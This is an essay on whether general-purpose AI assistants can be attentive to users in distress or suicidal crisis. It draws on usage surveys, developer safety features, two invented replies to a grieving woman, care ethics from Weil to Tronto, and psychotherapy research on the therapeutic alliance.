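# Can AI assistants be attentive to people in distress?

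## Distressed users and the two kinds of answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People mostly use them to look things up and to get work done, but they also write to them in grief, in panic and while thinking about suicide. These assistants have far more users than therapy chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, concludes that general-purpose assistants have become the default for many people in crisis, though nobody has validated them clinically for that use.

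Developers, clinicians and philosophers disagree about how an assistant should answer such a message. Some systems give a helpline number and stop, while others keep talking. This practical dispute reflects an older one about what it takes to pay attention to a suffering person and whether a program can do it.

### Distress and crisis

Distress is any acute suffering that a user discloses, such as that of a widower who cannot face his empty house or a student shaking before an exam. A crisis is narrower. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope, often with suicidal thoughts, self-injury or an inability to function. This definition does not require suicidal thoughts, so a parent who has stopped being able to get up and feed the children may be in crisis. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment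 in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes crises more broadly, as marked by acute distress or thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which could include the shaking student.

An assistant has to judge which kind of answer a user needs, because a helpline number is out of place in ordinary grief and someone who is planning suicide needs more than sympathy. The difference is hard to see from outside. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the range clinicians use, from self-harm without any wish to die, through a passive wish to be dead, to active thoughts, planning and an attempt. People move along this range in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation. Clinicians also cannot predict with any certainty who will attempt suicide. The primer quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four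 of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

### How many people write

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the source of the most widely cited figure. It estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

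That number is uncertain. These conversations are rare, so a detection system that catches a useful share of them will also flag people who are in no danger, and OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods improved. The number also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, which leaves out passive wishes to be dead, panic attacks and nearly all grief. The total number of users in distress must be far larger, but OpenAI gave no estimate of it.

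The estimate dates from October 2025. ChatGPT's user base has since grown and become more global and diverse, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). At the old rate, every additional 100 million weekly users would add 150,000 people a week to the estimate. It is unknown whether that rate still holds, since newer users may differ from earlier ones.

KFF (2026), a health-policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. Much of that was looking up symptoms or treatments; 9% had talked through personal concerns with it, as they might with a companion. That 9% is close to the result in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), where 10% of US adults surveyed in February said they ever use chatbots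 for emotional support or advice. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a much higher figure, 48.7%, but it comes from an online sample of 499 adults who all identified themselves as having a mental health condition.

The share differs greatly by age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts it at 20% for adults under 30 and 2% for those aged 65 and over. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A year earlier, the same team had found 13.1%, using slightly different wording. Of the young people who had asked, 63.3% had told no one that they did so. Some may still have told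 someone about the trouble itself. Across the whole sample, 21.1% had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, and they were more likely than the rest to have asked a chatbot.

People write to an assistant partly because they lack other help. In the KFF poll, 30% of uninsured adults had turned to AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 adults who had used an assistant during a crisis. The main reasons they gave were that they could not get to a professional or were afraid of burdening the people around them. The researchers recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, so the accounts show why some people write to an assistant, but not how common each reason is.

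### How a reply comes about

The reply to a distressed message comes mainly from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a conversation, though other software can also shape what the user sees. Developers train the model further on the kinds of replies they want. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the appropriate ones. The company judges what is appropriate partly from people's feedback and partly from its own written descriptions of the character it wants Claude to have. OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. It also drew on more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal answers or rated the model's. Clinicians who scored the same replies agreed with one another about what made a good answer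 only 71% to 77% of the time.

The model also receives standing instructions from the developer, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. Anthropic's system prompt includes guidance on handling sensitive conversations with care. Company policy and, in some places, the law affect what these prompts contain.

An assistant may run alongside a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories. On Claude's website, a classifier scans conversations, including fiction, for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from this detection system, not from Claude, and doesn't reappear for about two hours after it is shown. Detection can also change the reply. Saltz and Leibowicz describe Google's approach with Gemini, as of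 early 2026, as redirecting a user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when a message looks highly likely to concern suicide or self-harm. OpenAI has moved some sensitive conversations to a different, safer model. It has also acknowledged that some content got past its blocks, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

When a kind paragraph appears beside a helpline banner, the model wrote the paragraph and a separate classifier triggered the banner. Either program can miss a sign of danger that the other picks up, so anyone asking whether "the assistant" noticed something has to consider each one separately.

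Attentiveness also depends on memory. The model works from earlier messages in the same chat, but much less carries over from one chat to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an addition called safety summaries, in which a specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, apart from the memory that personalizes ordinary chats, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. Someone who writes about despair on Monday and asks a harmless-looking question on Thursday might therefore get a more careful answer than the question alone would prompt.

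Even with all this in place, an assistant that works through text lacks much of the information a friend in the room would have. It cannot see the person or hear how flat their voice is. The best predictors of suicide are past attempts and self-harm, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that most AI systems have no access to that history. If the user closes the window, the assistant doesn't learn what happens next. Anthropic does not pass conversations to the helplines in its banner, so a user who calls one has to explain everything again.

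An assistant also usually cannot send anyone to help. A helpline worker who thinks a caller is in imminent danger can sometimes call the emergency services. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that alerted the police about a user at risk of suicide or connected that user directly to human support. OpenAI had given privacy as its reason for not involving the police.

ChatGPT has a partial exception, a feature called Trusted Contact, which users must switch on in advance. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first. Trained staff review the case before any alert goes out, and OpenAI aims to finish that review in under an hour, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The feature does not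 help users who had nobody to name or never thought to name anyone.

### One message and two replies

The following message is invented, and so are both replies to it. A woman writes to an assistant at ten past four in the morning:

"My mum died five weeks ago and I've hardly slept since. My sister rings every night to check on me. She's got two kids and a job and I can hear how tired she is. They'd all have an easier time of it without me to worry about. Sorry, I don't know why I'm telling a computer this."

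She does not mention suicide. Most of the message expresses grief and exhaustion, as one would expect after five weeks. The sentence about her family having an easier time is harder to interpret. It might express the guilt of someone who hates being looked after, but it might also be a sign of danger. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, which Saltz and Leibowicz summarize, people can come to want to die when they feel both that they are a burden and that they do not belong. Nobody could tell from her words alone whether she is in distress or in crisis.

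One possible answer is a scripted referral, a fixed message that directs the user to a helpline or emergency service whatever the user has said:

"I'm sorry you're going through a difficult time. You don't have to face this alone. If you are thinking about harming yourself, please contact a crisis helpline or your local emergency services now. Trained counsellors are available 24 hours a day. It may also help to talk to a friend or family member."

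The other is individualized engagement, a reply fitted to what this user has said, which asks, listens and keeps the conversation open:

"I'm sorry about your mum. Five weeks is so little time, and hardly sleeping makes all of it harder. You said they'd have an easier time without you to worry about. Some people who say that mean they hate being fussed over, and some mean they've been thinking about ending their life. Have you been thinking about ending your life? You can say so plainly here. I'm an AI, so I can't see how you are or send anyone to you. If you might act on thoughts like that tonight, please ring a crisis line or the emergency number now. If you're not sure how to start, we can work out the first sentence together. If it's not that, I'd like to hear about her, or about what the nights are like."

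Both replies mention a crisis line, so they don't differ on whether to refer her. The scripted one would read the same if she had lost a job or failed an exam. Its last sentence sends her to her family, but she already feels she is asking too much of them. Kaveladze and colleagues worry that someone opening up for the first time will feel dismissed by such a message and be less willing to try again. Still, the script has advantages. Its developer can have clinicians check every word before anyone sees it, and it can't misinterpret what she wrote because it doesn't depend on interpreting it.

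The second reply picks out one sentence and puts a blunt question to a woman who may only be tired and sad, so it depends on reading her correctly. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, most of whom work for the mental health company Spring Health, offers a scoring guide that supports asking anyway. When there are signs of possible risk, the guide's best practice includes at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. Failing to clarify the risk counts as a high potential for harm, while flagging a risk that is not there counts as a lesser fault. If the conversation ended with the scripted reply, it would probably score badly on that item, since the script contains no such question. But the guide also penalizes replies that validate a user's despair or encourage reliance on the AI in place of people, and a model that composes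 its own sentences can do either, particularly as the conversation goes on.

Assistants on the market fall at various points between the two kinds of answer. Saltz and Leibowicz compared answers to explicit messages about suicide. One was a one-line refusal with a link, while another expressed sympathy and then listed helplines and people the user might turn to.

The two replies raise two questions. The first is whether a program can be attentive at all, or whether the second reply merely resembles what an attentive person would write. Care ethics provides one standard for judging this, and clinical research on the alliance, the working relationship between helper and client, provides another. The second question is which kind of answer serves people better, and it would remain open even if the first were resolved. An inattentive reply might still get this woman through to the morning, and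 a fluent reply that fits her situation might keep her typing when she could have been talking to her sister.

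## What care ethics asks of an attentive person

Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that took shape in the 1980s, largely in the work of feminist writers. It starts from the fact that everyone depends on other people, whether in infancy, illness or old age. A care ethicist asks what a particular person needs and how someone should respond, whereas a Kantian looks for the rule that applies to the case and a utilitarian adds up consequences. Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, considers it an open question whether care ethics is a complete moral theory. It can supply a standard for attentiveness either way.

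Attentiveness here means noticing the need another person actually has, both before and while responding to it. The idea is older than care ethics. The French philosopher Simone Weil, who died in 1943, was the first to state it fully, and Iris Murdoch borrowed it from her. Nel Noddings and Joan Tronto later built it into their accounts of care, though they disagree about what care depends on.

### Weil and Murdoch on attention

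In *Reflections on the Right Use of School Studies*, Weil (1951) observed that pupils told to pay attention frown, hold their breath and stiffen their muscles, but two minutes later can't say what they were attending to. For Weil, real attention is a negative effort in which a person suspends her own thinking and leaves it empty, ready to receive whatever is in front of her. She keeps what she knows within reach but lower down, as someone on a mountain who looks ahead also sees the forests below without looking at them. Weil attributed both bad translations and absurd answers in geometry to seizing on an idea too soon.

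Attending to someone who suffers takes the same discipline. Weil retells a legend in which the Grail belongs to the first visitor who asks its guardian, a king three-quarters paralysed by a wound, "What are you going through?" Loving one's neighbour, she writes, simply means being able to ask that question. Whoever asks it recognizes the sufferer as a person rather than a specimen of the category "unfortunate". Pity and a warm heart are not enough, presumably because people can feel both for someone they have already classified. Weil thought the capacity for this attention so rare that she called it a miracle, and she believed nearly everyone who claims to have it is wrong.

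Weil used the word affliction for the most extreme suffering. Thomas (2020) explains in *Simone Weil* that she believed thought flees from affliction as an animal flees from death, and that fluent speech drowns it out. She pictured a vagrant accused of stealing a carrot, who stands tongue-tied while a comfortable judge keeps up a stream of questions and witticisms. The cry of the afflicted, "Why am I being hurt?", has no adequate answer, and they need someone to hear it. This would count against almost any reply to a person in distress if Weil had not also made room for practical help. Listening comes first because the right help depends on it, but her essay on schoolwork ends by saying that the habit of attention may one day let someone give a sufferer "exactly the help required to save him".

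Murdoch, a British novelist and philosopher, took the word attention from Weil and used it for "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". In her essay "The Idea of Perfection", a mother-in-law feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar and tiresomely juvenile, though she behaves beautifully and lets none of this show. Then she reflects that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see the young woman as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than childish. Murdoch supposes that the daughter-in-law has by now emigrated or died, so the mother-in-law's behaviour towards her cannot have changed.

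In *The Ethics of Attention*, Caprioglio Panizza reads the example as an argument for the moral importance of the inner life, because something of moral worth happens in it although nobody acts. The example also shows that good manners are weak evidence of seeing someone accurately, since the mother-in-law was perfectly polite the whole time she saw the young woman wrongly.

The daughter-in-law gains nothing from the change, so in this respect the example is a poor guide to helping people. A person in distress needs the attention to reach her. Caprioglio Panizza cites a 28-year-old woman who had slept rough in London for 18 months and told a journalist that the worst thing about it was "not being seen".

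### Noddings on care between two people

In *Caring*, the American philosopher of education Nel Noddings (1984) made that link between two people part of her definition of care. She says care begins with engrossment, which means being fully receptive to what the other person is going through. She distinguishes this from imagining oneself in the other person's place, because someone who does that is still asking how she would feel. Noddings imagines a mathematics teacher whose pupil says he hates mathematics. The teacher's first thought is to help him love it, so she projects her own tastes onto him without asking what it is like to hate the subject. If she does ask, she starts from mathematics as he sees it, bleak, jumbled and boring, and the two of them struggle with it together.

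Engrossment need not be intense or last long. Noddings describes having lunch with a colleague she has little respect for, who begins to talk unguardedly about his time in the wartime navy. For a few minutes she sees the scene as he saw it. Her professional opinion of him stays the same, but she is now prepared to care about him.

Engrossment leads to motivational displacement, in which the carer's motives turn from her own aims to the other person's need. She feels that she must do something, much as she would on her own behalf. But she keeps her judgement. In *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, Noddings accepts that a carer may disapprove of what someone wants or lack the means to provide it, but asks her to respond even then in a way that preserves the relation. In the same essay, Noddings softens Weil's demand that people empty their souls. She writes that they cannot really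 do this, but they can put their own projects aside and quiet their own values until they have heard what the other person is going through.

Care is complete only when the person cared for recognizes it. If she does not acknowledge the carer's effort in some way, the carer deserves credit for trying, but no caring relation exists. She can acknowledge it without giving thanks, as when an infant wriggles and reaches out, a patient sighs with relief, or a student happily gets on with the work.

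Noddings is therefore suspicious of care that follows rules. A carer who is engrossed in one particular person will act differently with the next, so a fixed response suggests to Noddings that the carer mainly wants credit for caring. She tells of parents who asked a school to move their daughter up a year because she had read far ahead of her class during two long illnesses. The staff were cordial. They said "We understand" and "Of course", and remarked that professional parents all want to push their children. As the couple tried harder to explain, the staff kept smiling and answered faster. They were treating the couple as a type of parent, and their sympathetic phrases only made the couple more frustrated.

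Noddings accepts that carers need objective thinking to work out what would help, but she worries that they will switch to it too early or forget to come back from it, and treat the person as a problem to solve. She has also described engrossment as "not merely diagnostic", meaning that the carer does not measure the other person against a preset ideal. A nurse may need every item on a risk checklist, but on this view she can complete it without attending to the patient.

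Bennett objects to making recognition a necessary condition of care. Responses take so many forms that a carer can't be sure which of them count, and Noddings herself allows that people sometimes respond as though they felt cared for when they did not. Noddings's definition also leaves little room for partial or clumsy care. Bennett prefers to speak of degrees of care, which seems right for people in distress. Someone in a panic at night may be unable to take in a friend's kindness until the next day, and it would be odd to conclude that the friend who sat up with her had not been caring for her until then. Recognition still matters because the carer can learn from it. Bennett also quotes another care ethicist, Eva Kittay, who observes that merely sensing someone's wish to care can help a person flourish.

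### Tronto on care as a shared practice

In *Creating Caring Institutions*, the political scientist Joan Tronto (2010) treats care as work that people do. She and Berenice Fisher defined it to include everything people do to maintain and repair their world. In Utne Reader's *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, Tronto criticizes the common view of care as an extra added to a task, such as a nurse's chat with patients before bedtime. She and Fisher divided care into phases so that people could describe more precisely what caring well involves.

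*The Capacity to Care* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) matches each of the four original phases of care to a moral quality. Caring about someone means noticing that a need exists, which calls for attentiveness. Caring for someone means taking on the job of meeting that need, which calls for responsibility. Care giving is the actual work, which calls for competence. Care receiving calls for responsiveness, because the carer checks how the person received the care and adjusts accordingly. What she learns gives her something new to notice, so the process is a cycle.

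Different people can take on different phases of care. Suppose a neighbour notices that a widower no longer opens his curtains. The widower's daughter decides the family must do something, and a volunteer cooks for him. A week later the neighbour sees the meals in his bin and asks him about them. He says he can cook but can't bear to eat alone.

Noddings would ask whether any of the three was engrossed in him. For her, care depends on the carer's state, and useful acts can't replace that state. She gives the example of a Mr Smith, who keeps his elderly mother in a nursing home and might say, "I do care. I pay the bills, don't I?" Noddings doubts that he cares, but on Tronto's account his payments would be a small part of his mother's care. Noddings concludes that no institution or nation can be ethical in a deep sense, because it cannot meet another person as a carer does. According to Tronto,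 Noddings thinks care services should model themselves on the family.

Tronto thinks that care outside the family can be outstanding, but an institution has to discuss openly what the care is for, who has power over whom and how each person likes things done. In a family that cares well, everyone already knows these things.

The disagreement would matter to someone who rang a crisis line. The volunteer who answers may be tired and working from a guide. A supervisor trained her, and a charity funds the line. Noddings's account counts the call as care only if the volunteer is receptive to the caller while they talk. Tronto's account also includes the training, the rota and the funding, any of which can ruin the call or help a volunteer get through a bad night. Her account explains more of how help reaches people. But the caller would still notice if the volunteer were only reading from the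 guide, and Noddings's account better explains what the call would lack, which is the volunteer's receptiveness to the caller.

Tronto later added a fifth phase, caring with. Kim and colleagues explain that it requires both givers and receivers of care to have a say in what care people need and how to provide it. They pair it with solidarity and treat it as a condition on the whole process, separate from the cycle of the other four phases. Caring with fits the view Parra Jounou and Tronto (2024) describe, that a society cannot fix its shortage of care without also fixing its shortage of democracy.

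### Who decides what someone needs

Tronto wanted people who receive care to have a say in it because she saw a constant danger of paternalism, in which carers assume they know what people need better than those people do. She gives the example of a frail woman with osteoporosis whose daughter wants her to be safe. The mother refuses to move into assisted living because the homes in her area forbid pets, and her life would be much poorer without her dog. The homes follow a standard idea of what frail people need, which doesn't include a dog.

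Tronto argues that any institution that presumes needs are fixed is likely to be mistaken and to do harm in trying to meet them. She also sees a warning sign when carers exclude those receiving care from judgements about it, on the grounds that those people lack expertise. If they make suggestions anyway, staff tend to see the suggestions as resistance.

Responsiveness guards against paternalism because it brings in evidence that the carer did not choose. A carer who has misread a need can carry out the other phases conscientiously and still fail, as the widower's helpers did. They saw that something was wrong, took responsibility and cooked good meals. Only his reaction showed them that food was not the problem. Bennett notes that when someone cannot react, Tronto lets other people in the setting judge how well the care worked.

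A responsive carer doesn't simply do what people ask. Tronto generally expects people to determine their own needs, but she accepts that some needs take professional expertise to identify and that other people can manipulate or distort what disadvantaged people say they need. She also distrusts customer satisfaction surveys because they assume a rational, well-informed person with a free choice, and people who need care are often not in that position.

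A woman in a suicidal crisis may say that all she needs is for everyone to leave her alone. A carer should take this seriously as an account of her experience, but not simply accept it. Tronto's general remedy for conflicts over needs is to give people a place to argue them out. That takes time, and in an emergency someone may have to act on a judgement and find out afterwards how the person responded.

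### The carer's state, the carer's conduct and the effect

The four writers' requirements fall into three groups, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

Some requirements concern the carer's state of mind, which nobody else can observe directly. These include Weil's suspended thought, Murdoch's just and loving gaze, and Noddings's engrossment and motivational displacement. Noddings suggests that an onlooker check whether the carer's action helps, or is reasonably likely to, and whether it varies with the person and the situation. She says that these signs are fallible.

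Other requirements concern the carer's conduct. An observer can hear whether a person asks Weil's question to the wounded king. Tronto's attentiveness, responsibility and competence show in what people say and do, and so does the checking and adjusting that is part of responsiveness. "Caring with" is also conduct, mostly by the people who design and run a service. An observer can judge whether these requirements are met from a record, provided that it covers the whole exchange.

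The remaining requirements concern the effect on the person cared for. Noddings asks that the person recognize the care, and Tronto asks whether it met their need. Either can happen without the other. The school psychologist in Noddings's story did recommend moving the girl up a year, as her parents had asked, but they never felt comfortable with school officials again. A person can also come away from a conversation feeling deeply understood but no better able to get through the night.

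Someone can also satisfy one group but not another. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example behaved impeccably while her state of mind was unjust. Bennett discusses Kittay's example of someone who means to care for a plant but kills it by watering it from a glass that turns out to hold vinegar. Whether someone counts as attentive therefore depends on which group is being applied. Weil and Murdoch look mainly to the carer's state, Tronto looks to conduct and effect, and Noddings wants all three.

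### The two replies, phase by phase

Tronto's phases can be used to compare the scripted referral with the individualized reply, both invented, to the bereaved woman who wrote at 4:10 a.m. The wording of these replies is evidence only of conduct.

The scripted referral shows almost no attentiveness to her need as she experiences it. "A difficult time" would fit anyone. Something may well have detected danger before the message appeared, but the message doesn't tell her what it was. The individualized reply responds to her mother's death, the five weeks, the lack of sleep and the remark about her family. It leaves open what that remark means, following Weil's advice not to seize on the first idea that comes to mind. But it doesn't mention the sister who rings every night, who is both a sign that someone is looking out for her and the source of much of her guilt. It also doesn't acknowledge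 her apology for telling a computer.

Responsibility is harder to assign. The scripted referral leaves it entirely to her to contact a helpline, a friend or her family. The individualized reply takes on a small, definite share of the responsibility by offering to help her work out what to say first on the phone. It also acknowledges that it can't see her or send anyone. Neither reply makes anybody responsible for whether she reaches help. Tronto complains that talk of carers and receivers tends to hide the people who are supposed to notice needs and those who are supposed to take responsibility for them. Here, nothing on the woman's screen identifies the people who decided what should happen when someone writes such a message.

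The scripted referral does best on competence, since clinicians can vet its wording and it names the right kinds of service, though its advice to turn to family suits this woman badly. The individualized reply asks directly about suicide, as Bentley and colleagues recommend. But it also includes an instruction for emergencies, an offer to rehearse a call and an invitation to talk about her mother, which together are a lot for someone who has hardly slept to take in. Neither reply gives a phone number, so she has to look one up unless a banner beside the conversation supplies it.

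No single reply can meet the requirement of responsiveness, which begins only after she has read the reply and reacted to it. The individualized reply prepares for this by asking a question whose answer could change what comes next. If she writes back, "God, no, I'm just so tired," a responsive assistant would believe her and turn to the tiredness, while staying alert to the possibility it had asked about. If it gave her the crisis line again instead, it would not be responding to her answer, even though it had started well. The scripted referral can also lead to a responsive exchange if something different follows it. But if she answers that her family is the last place she can turn and gets the same text again, the assistant has treated her objection much as the school staff treated the parents. If she closes the window after either reply, the assistant won't find out how she took it, though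 her sister might hear it in her voice the next evening.

Noddings's completion of care lies beyond a single reply for the same reason, since the recognition has to come from the woman herself.

Even a long conversation can't achieve "caring with", because that depends on who helped decide what an assistant should do when a bereaved person writes to it at night. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, but Tronto would also want people who have written such messages to have a say, and would not accept that they lack the expertise. She would probably also ask about the sister, who has two children, a job and a call to make every evening. The sister already does much of the caring, and nobody has asked her what she needs to keep it up.

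## What clinicians mean by an alliance, and how well it predicts recovery

Care ethicists argue mostly from examples, but psychotherapy researchers have spent more than forty years measuring something close to what Noddings and Tronto describe, and checking whether the clients who have it get better. They call it the alliance, a term from psychoanalysis that first meant the analyst's partnership with the reasonable part of the patient's mind.

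### Goals, tasks and bond

Most researchers still use a definition of the alliance from the 1970s, when new therapies were appearing quickly. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (1979), the American psychologist Edward Bordin proposed that every therapy contains an alliance, and that its strength matters more to the result than its kind. He divided the alliance into three parts.

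The client and therapist have to agree on the goals of their work. Bordin pointed out that psychoanalysis asks patients to accept that their own ways of thinking and acting contribute to their unhappiness. Someone who is malnourished or living among violent people can't be expected to care about that. He knew of one group of therapists who had succeeded with very poor patients, and he suspected this was because they were social workers, willing to start by helping patients stay alive and reasonably comfortable.

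The therapist and patient also have to agree on tasks, meaning what each of them will do. An analyst asks the patient to say whatever comes to mind, and a behaviour therapist may ask him to keep a daily record of the times he stood up for himself. Bordin thought such tasks would help only as far as the therapist could connect them vividly with the patient's sense of what was wrong.

The bond is the trust and attachment between therapist and patient, and it varies in kind as well as strength. For example, a therapist who gives the patient a form to fill in has a different kind of bond with them than a therapist who talks about her own feelings, but neither bond is necessarily stronger.

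Bordin wrote about therapy lasting months or years, but he expected the idea of an alliance to apply to teachers and students, and to community groups and their leaders. It can also describe a much shorter contact. He observed that a patient who is frightened enough can work with a therapist only on the fright itself, and may need the therapist to take charge. An alliance with someone in crisis might therefore have a single goal, such as getting through the night, and one or two tasks. The scripted referral gives the bereaved woman tasks before anyone has agreed on a goal with her.

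Therapist and patient can work toward agreement without either simply giving way. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) includes part of a fifth session with a man in treatment for anxiety. He says the therapist is the expert and should tell him what to do, then calls the diary he is supposed to keep "damned silly stuff". Rather than insist on the diary or drop it, the therapist asks what is silly about it. The man gradually admits that he is afraid of looking honestly at a wilder side of himself that he gave up when he married. The therapist then asks whether his wife reads the diary. The man isn't sure whether he should discuss it with her, which gives him and the therapist a better explanation for his reluctance than the diary being silly.

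### How researchers measure it

The Working Alliance Inventory is the standard questionnaire. Its original version had 36 statements, but researchers now often use a short form with 12. Clients rate how often each statement is true, from seldom to always, and the average gives a score from 1 to 5. One goal statement is that the client and therapist are working towards aims they both agreed on. A task statement is that they agree about the steps that would improve the client's situation, and a bond statement is that they respect each other. Researchers can easily adapt the wording to other settings. For *Attachment Style of Volunteer Counselors in Telephone Emergency Services Predicts Counseling Process*, a study of a crisis line, they replaced "patient" with "caller" and had the volunteers rate their own first calls.

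The three parts are less distinct in questionnaire scores than in Bordin's theory. Task and goal scores are so closely correlated that *Representation Learning for Interpersonal and Multimodal Behavior Dynamics* merges them. Scores also depend on the rater. Martins, Jolić Marjanović and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of assessment instruments for working alliance in psychological interventions with adolescents* that when each client fills in the form only once, a high score could reflect either a strong alliance or a generous rater. Trained observers can score recordings instead, but they can judge only outward behavior.

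Alliance questionnaires include a statement about whether the client believes the therapist is genuinely concerned for her welfare. Her answer is evidence about her belief. In Noddings's terms, a high score suggests that the person cared for has recognized care, but it doesn't show whether the carer was engrossed. That uncertainty rarely worries anyone when the therapist is human, but researchers now give the same questionnaires to chatbot users, as *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, 2025) describes.

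### What a correlation of .28 amounts to

Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues gathered 306 studies, based on 295 independent samples and about 30,000 clients, that compared the alliance during face-to-face therapy with the outcome at the end. They found an average correlation of .278, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relation. A 2011 analysis by much the same team found the same average to three decimal places.

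Squaring the correlation shows that about 8% of the variation in outcome is associated with differences in alliance. The rest is associated with other factors, such as how ill people were, what happened in their lives, and errors in measuring alliance and outcome.

Because 8% sounds negligible, psychologists often convert it into numbers of clients. Suppose that half of 200 clients improve, and that 100 of the 200 have a high alliance and 100 a low one. Psychologists add half the correlation, 14 percentage points, to 50% for the first group and subtract it for the second, so 64 of the high-alliance clients improve, compared with 36 of the others. This slightly overstates the difference, because it treats alliance and improvement as things a client either has or lacks. If both are matters of degree that follow a bell curve, splitting each at its midpoint gives about 59 against 41. Either way,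 many clients improve despite a poor alliance, and many with a good one do not.

The correlation also varied widely around the average between studies, although only 2% of the samples had a negative one. The type of therapy made no significant difference to the correlation. It was weaker among people in treatment for drug or alcohol problems (.14) and eating disorders (.15).

The figures for remote therapy are less settled. In a separate analysis of 23 samples, with 1,178 clients who had therapy by internet, email, video or phone, Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of .275 between alliance and outcome. Two later analyses found lower correlations. *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026) reports .21 across 40 samples and 2,864 participants, which accounts for about 4% of the differences in outcome. *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes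 in teletherapy* (2024), which covers only therapy by video or telephone, reports .15 across 34 samples, or about 2%.

*Responsible Relations*, a review of therapy by text, reports that clients in internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy rate the alliance at least as highly as clients who meet a therapist in person, though therapists doubt their own ability to form one online. The alliance may still predict recovery less well online, since its strength and its correlation with recovery are separate measures.

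The 2026 analysis also separates Bordin's three parts of the alliance. Agreement on tasks predicted outcome best, at .25, followed by goals at .19 and the bond at .12. Task and goal scores overlap so much that their order means little. But in internet-based programmes, clients' sense that they were doing something useful predicted improvement better than their warmth towards the helper did.

### Which comes first

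None of these correlations shows that a good alliance makes people better. Early improvement could produce the high score, since a client who starts sleeping again after two sessions will probably think well of her therapist. Alliance scores from the first five sessions correlated with outcome at .22, and scores from near the end of treatment, when clients know whether therapy has worked, correlated at .30, which gives some reason to suspect that improvement raises the scores.

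Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues tested this explanation with 66 studies that had also adjusted for factors such as how ill clients were at the start and how much they improved early on. The correlation fell only from .25 to .22, a difference small enough to be chance. Early gains therefore seem to explain little of the correlation, though researchers can adjust only for what they measured. An experiment would answer the question, but no one can ethically assign clients to a therapist who will treat them badly.

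A better test is to follow the same client from week to week. Comparing different clients confuses the effect of the alliance with the effects of other differences between them. Agreeable people, for example, may rate their therapists highly and also have friends who help them recover. Comparing each client's sessions with her own average removes the differences that stay constant.

Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, compared alliance ratings and symptoms over the first seven sessions of 5,350 patients, using the original data from 17 studies in nine countries. They measured both in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each patient's scores usually varied. When a patient rated the alliance one standard deviation above her own average, her symptoms at the next session were about 0.07 standard deviations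 below her average, allowing for how she had been before. Conversely, when she arrived with symptoms one standard deviation worse than usual, she rated the alliance in that session about 0.15 standard deviations lower.

Both effects are small. Their sizes aren't comparable, even though the second looks twice as large, because the first spans a week and the second about fifty minutes. The researchers describe a spiral in which feeling better and working well together reinforce each other. Their method can't rule out influences that change from week to week. For example, good news at home might improve both a patient's mood and her view of her therapist. The link from alliance to later symptoms was weaker in patients whose symptoms were worse overall, which is less encouraging for people in acute distress.

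### Empathy and repair

Therapists' empathy predicts outcome about as well as the alliance does. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) found a correlation of .28 across 82 samples and 6,138 clients. The two results aren't independent evidence, because a client who feels understood is likely to score the bond highly too. Clients', therapists' and observers' impressions of empathy all predicted outcome better than measures of how accurately the therapist had understood the client. Murdoch would find that uncomfortable, since she cared about seeing the other person as they are. The difference may partly reflect how hard accuracy is to test.

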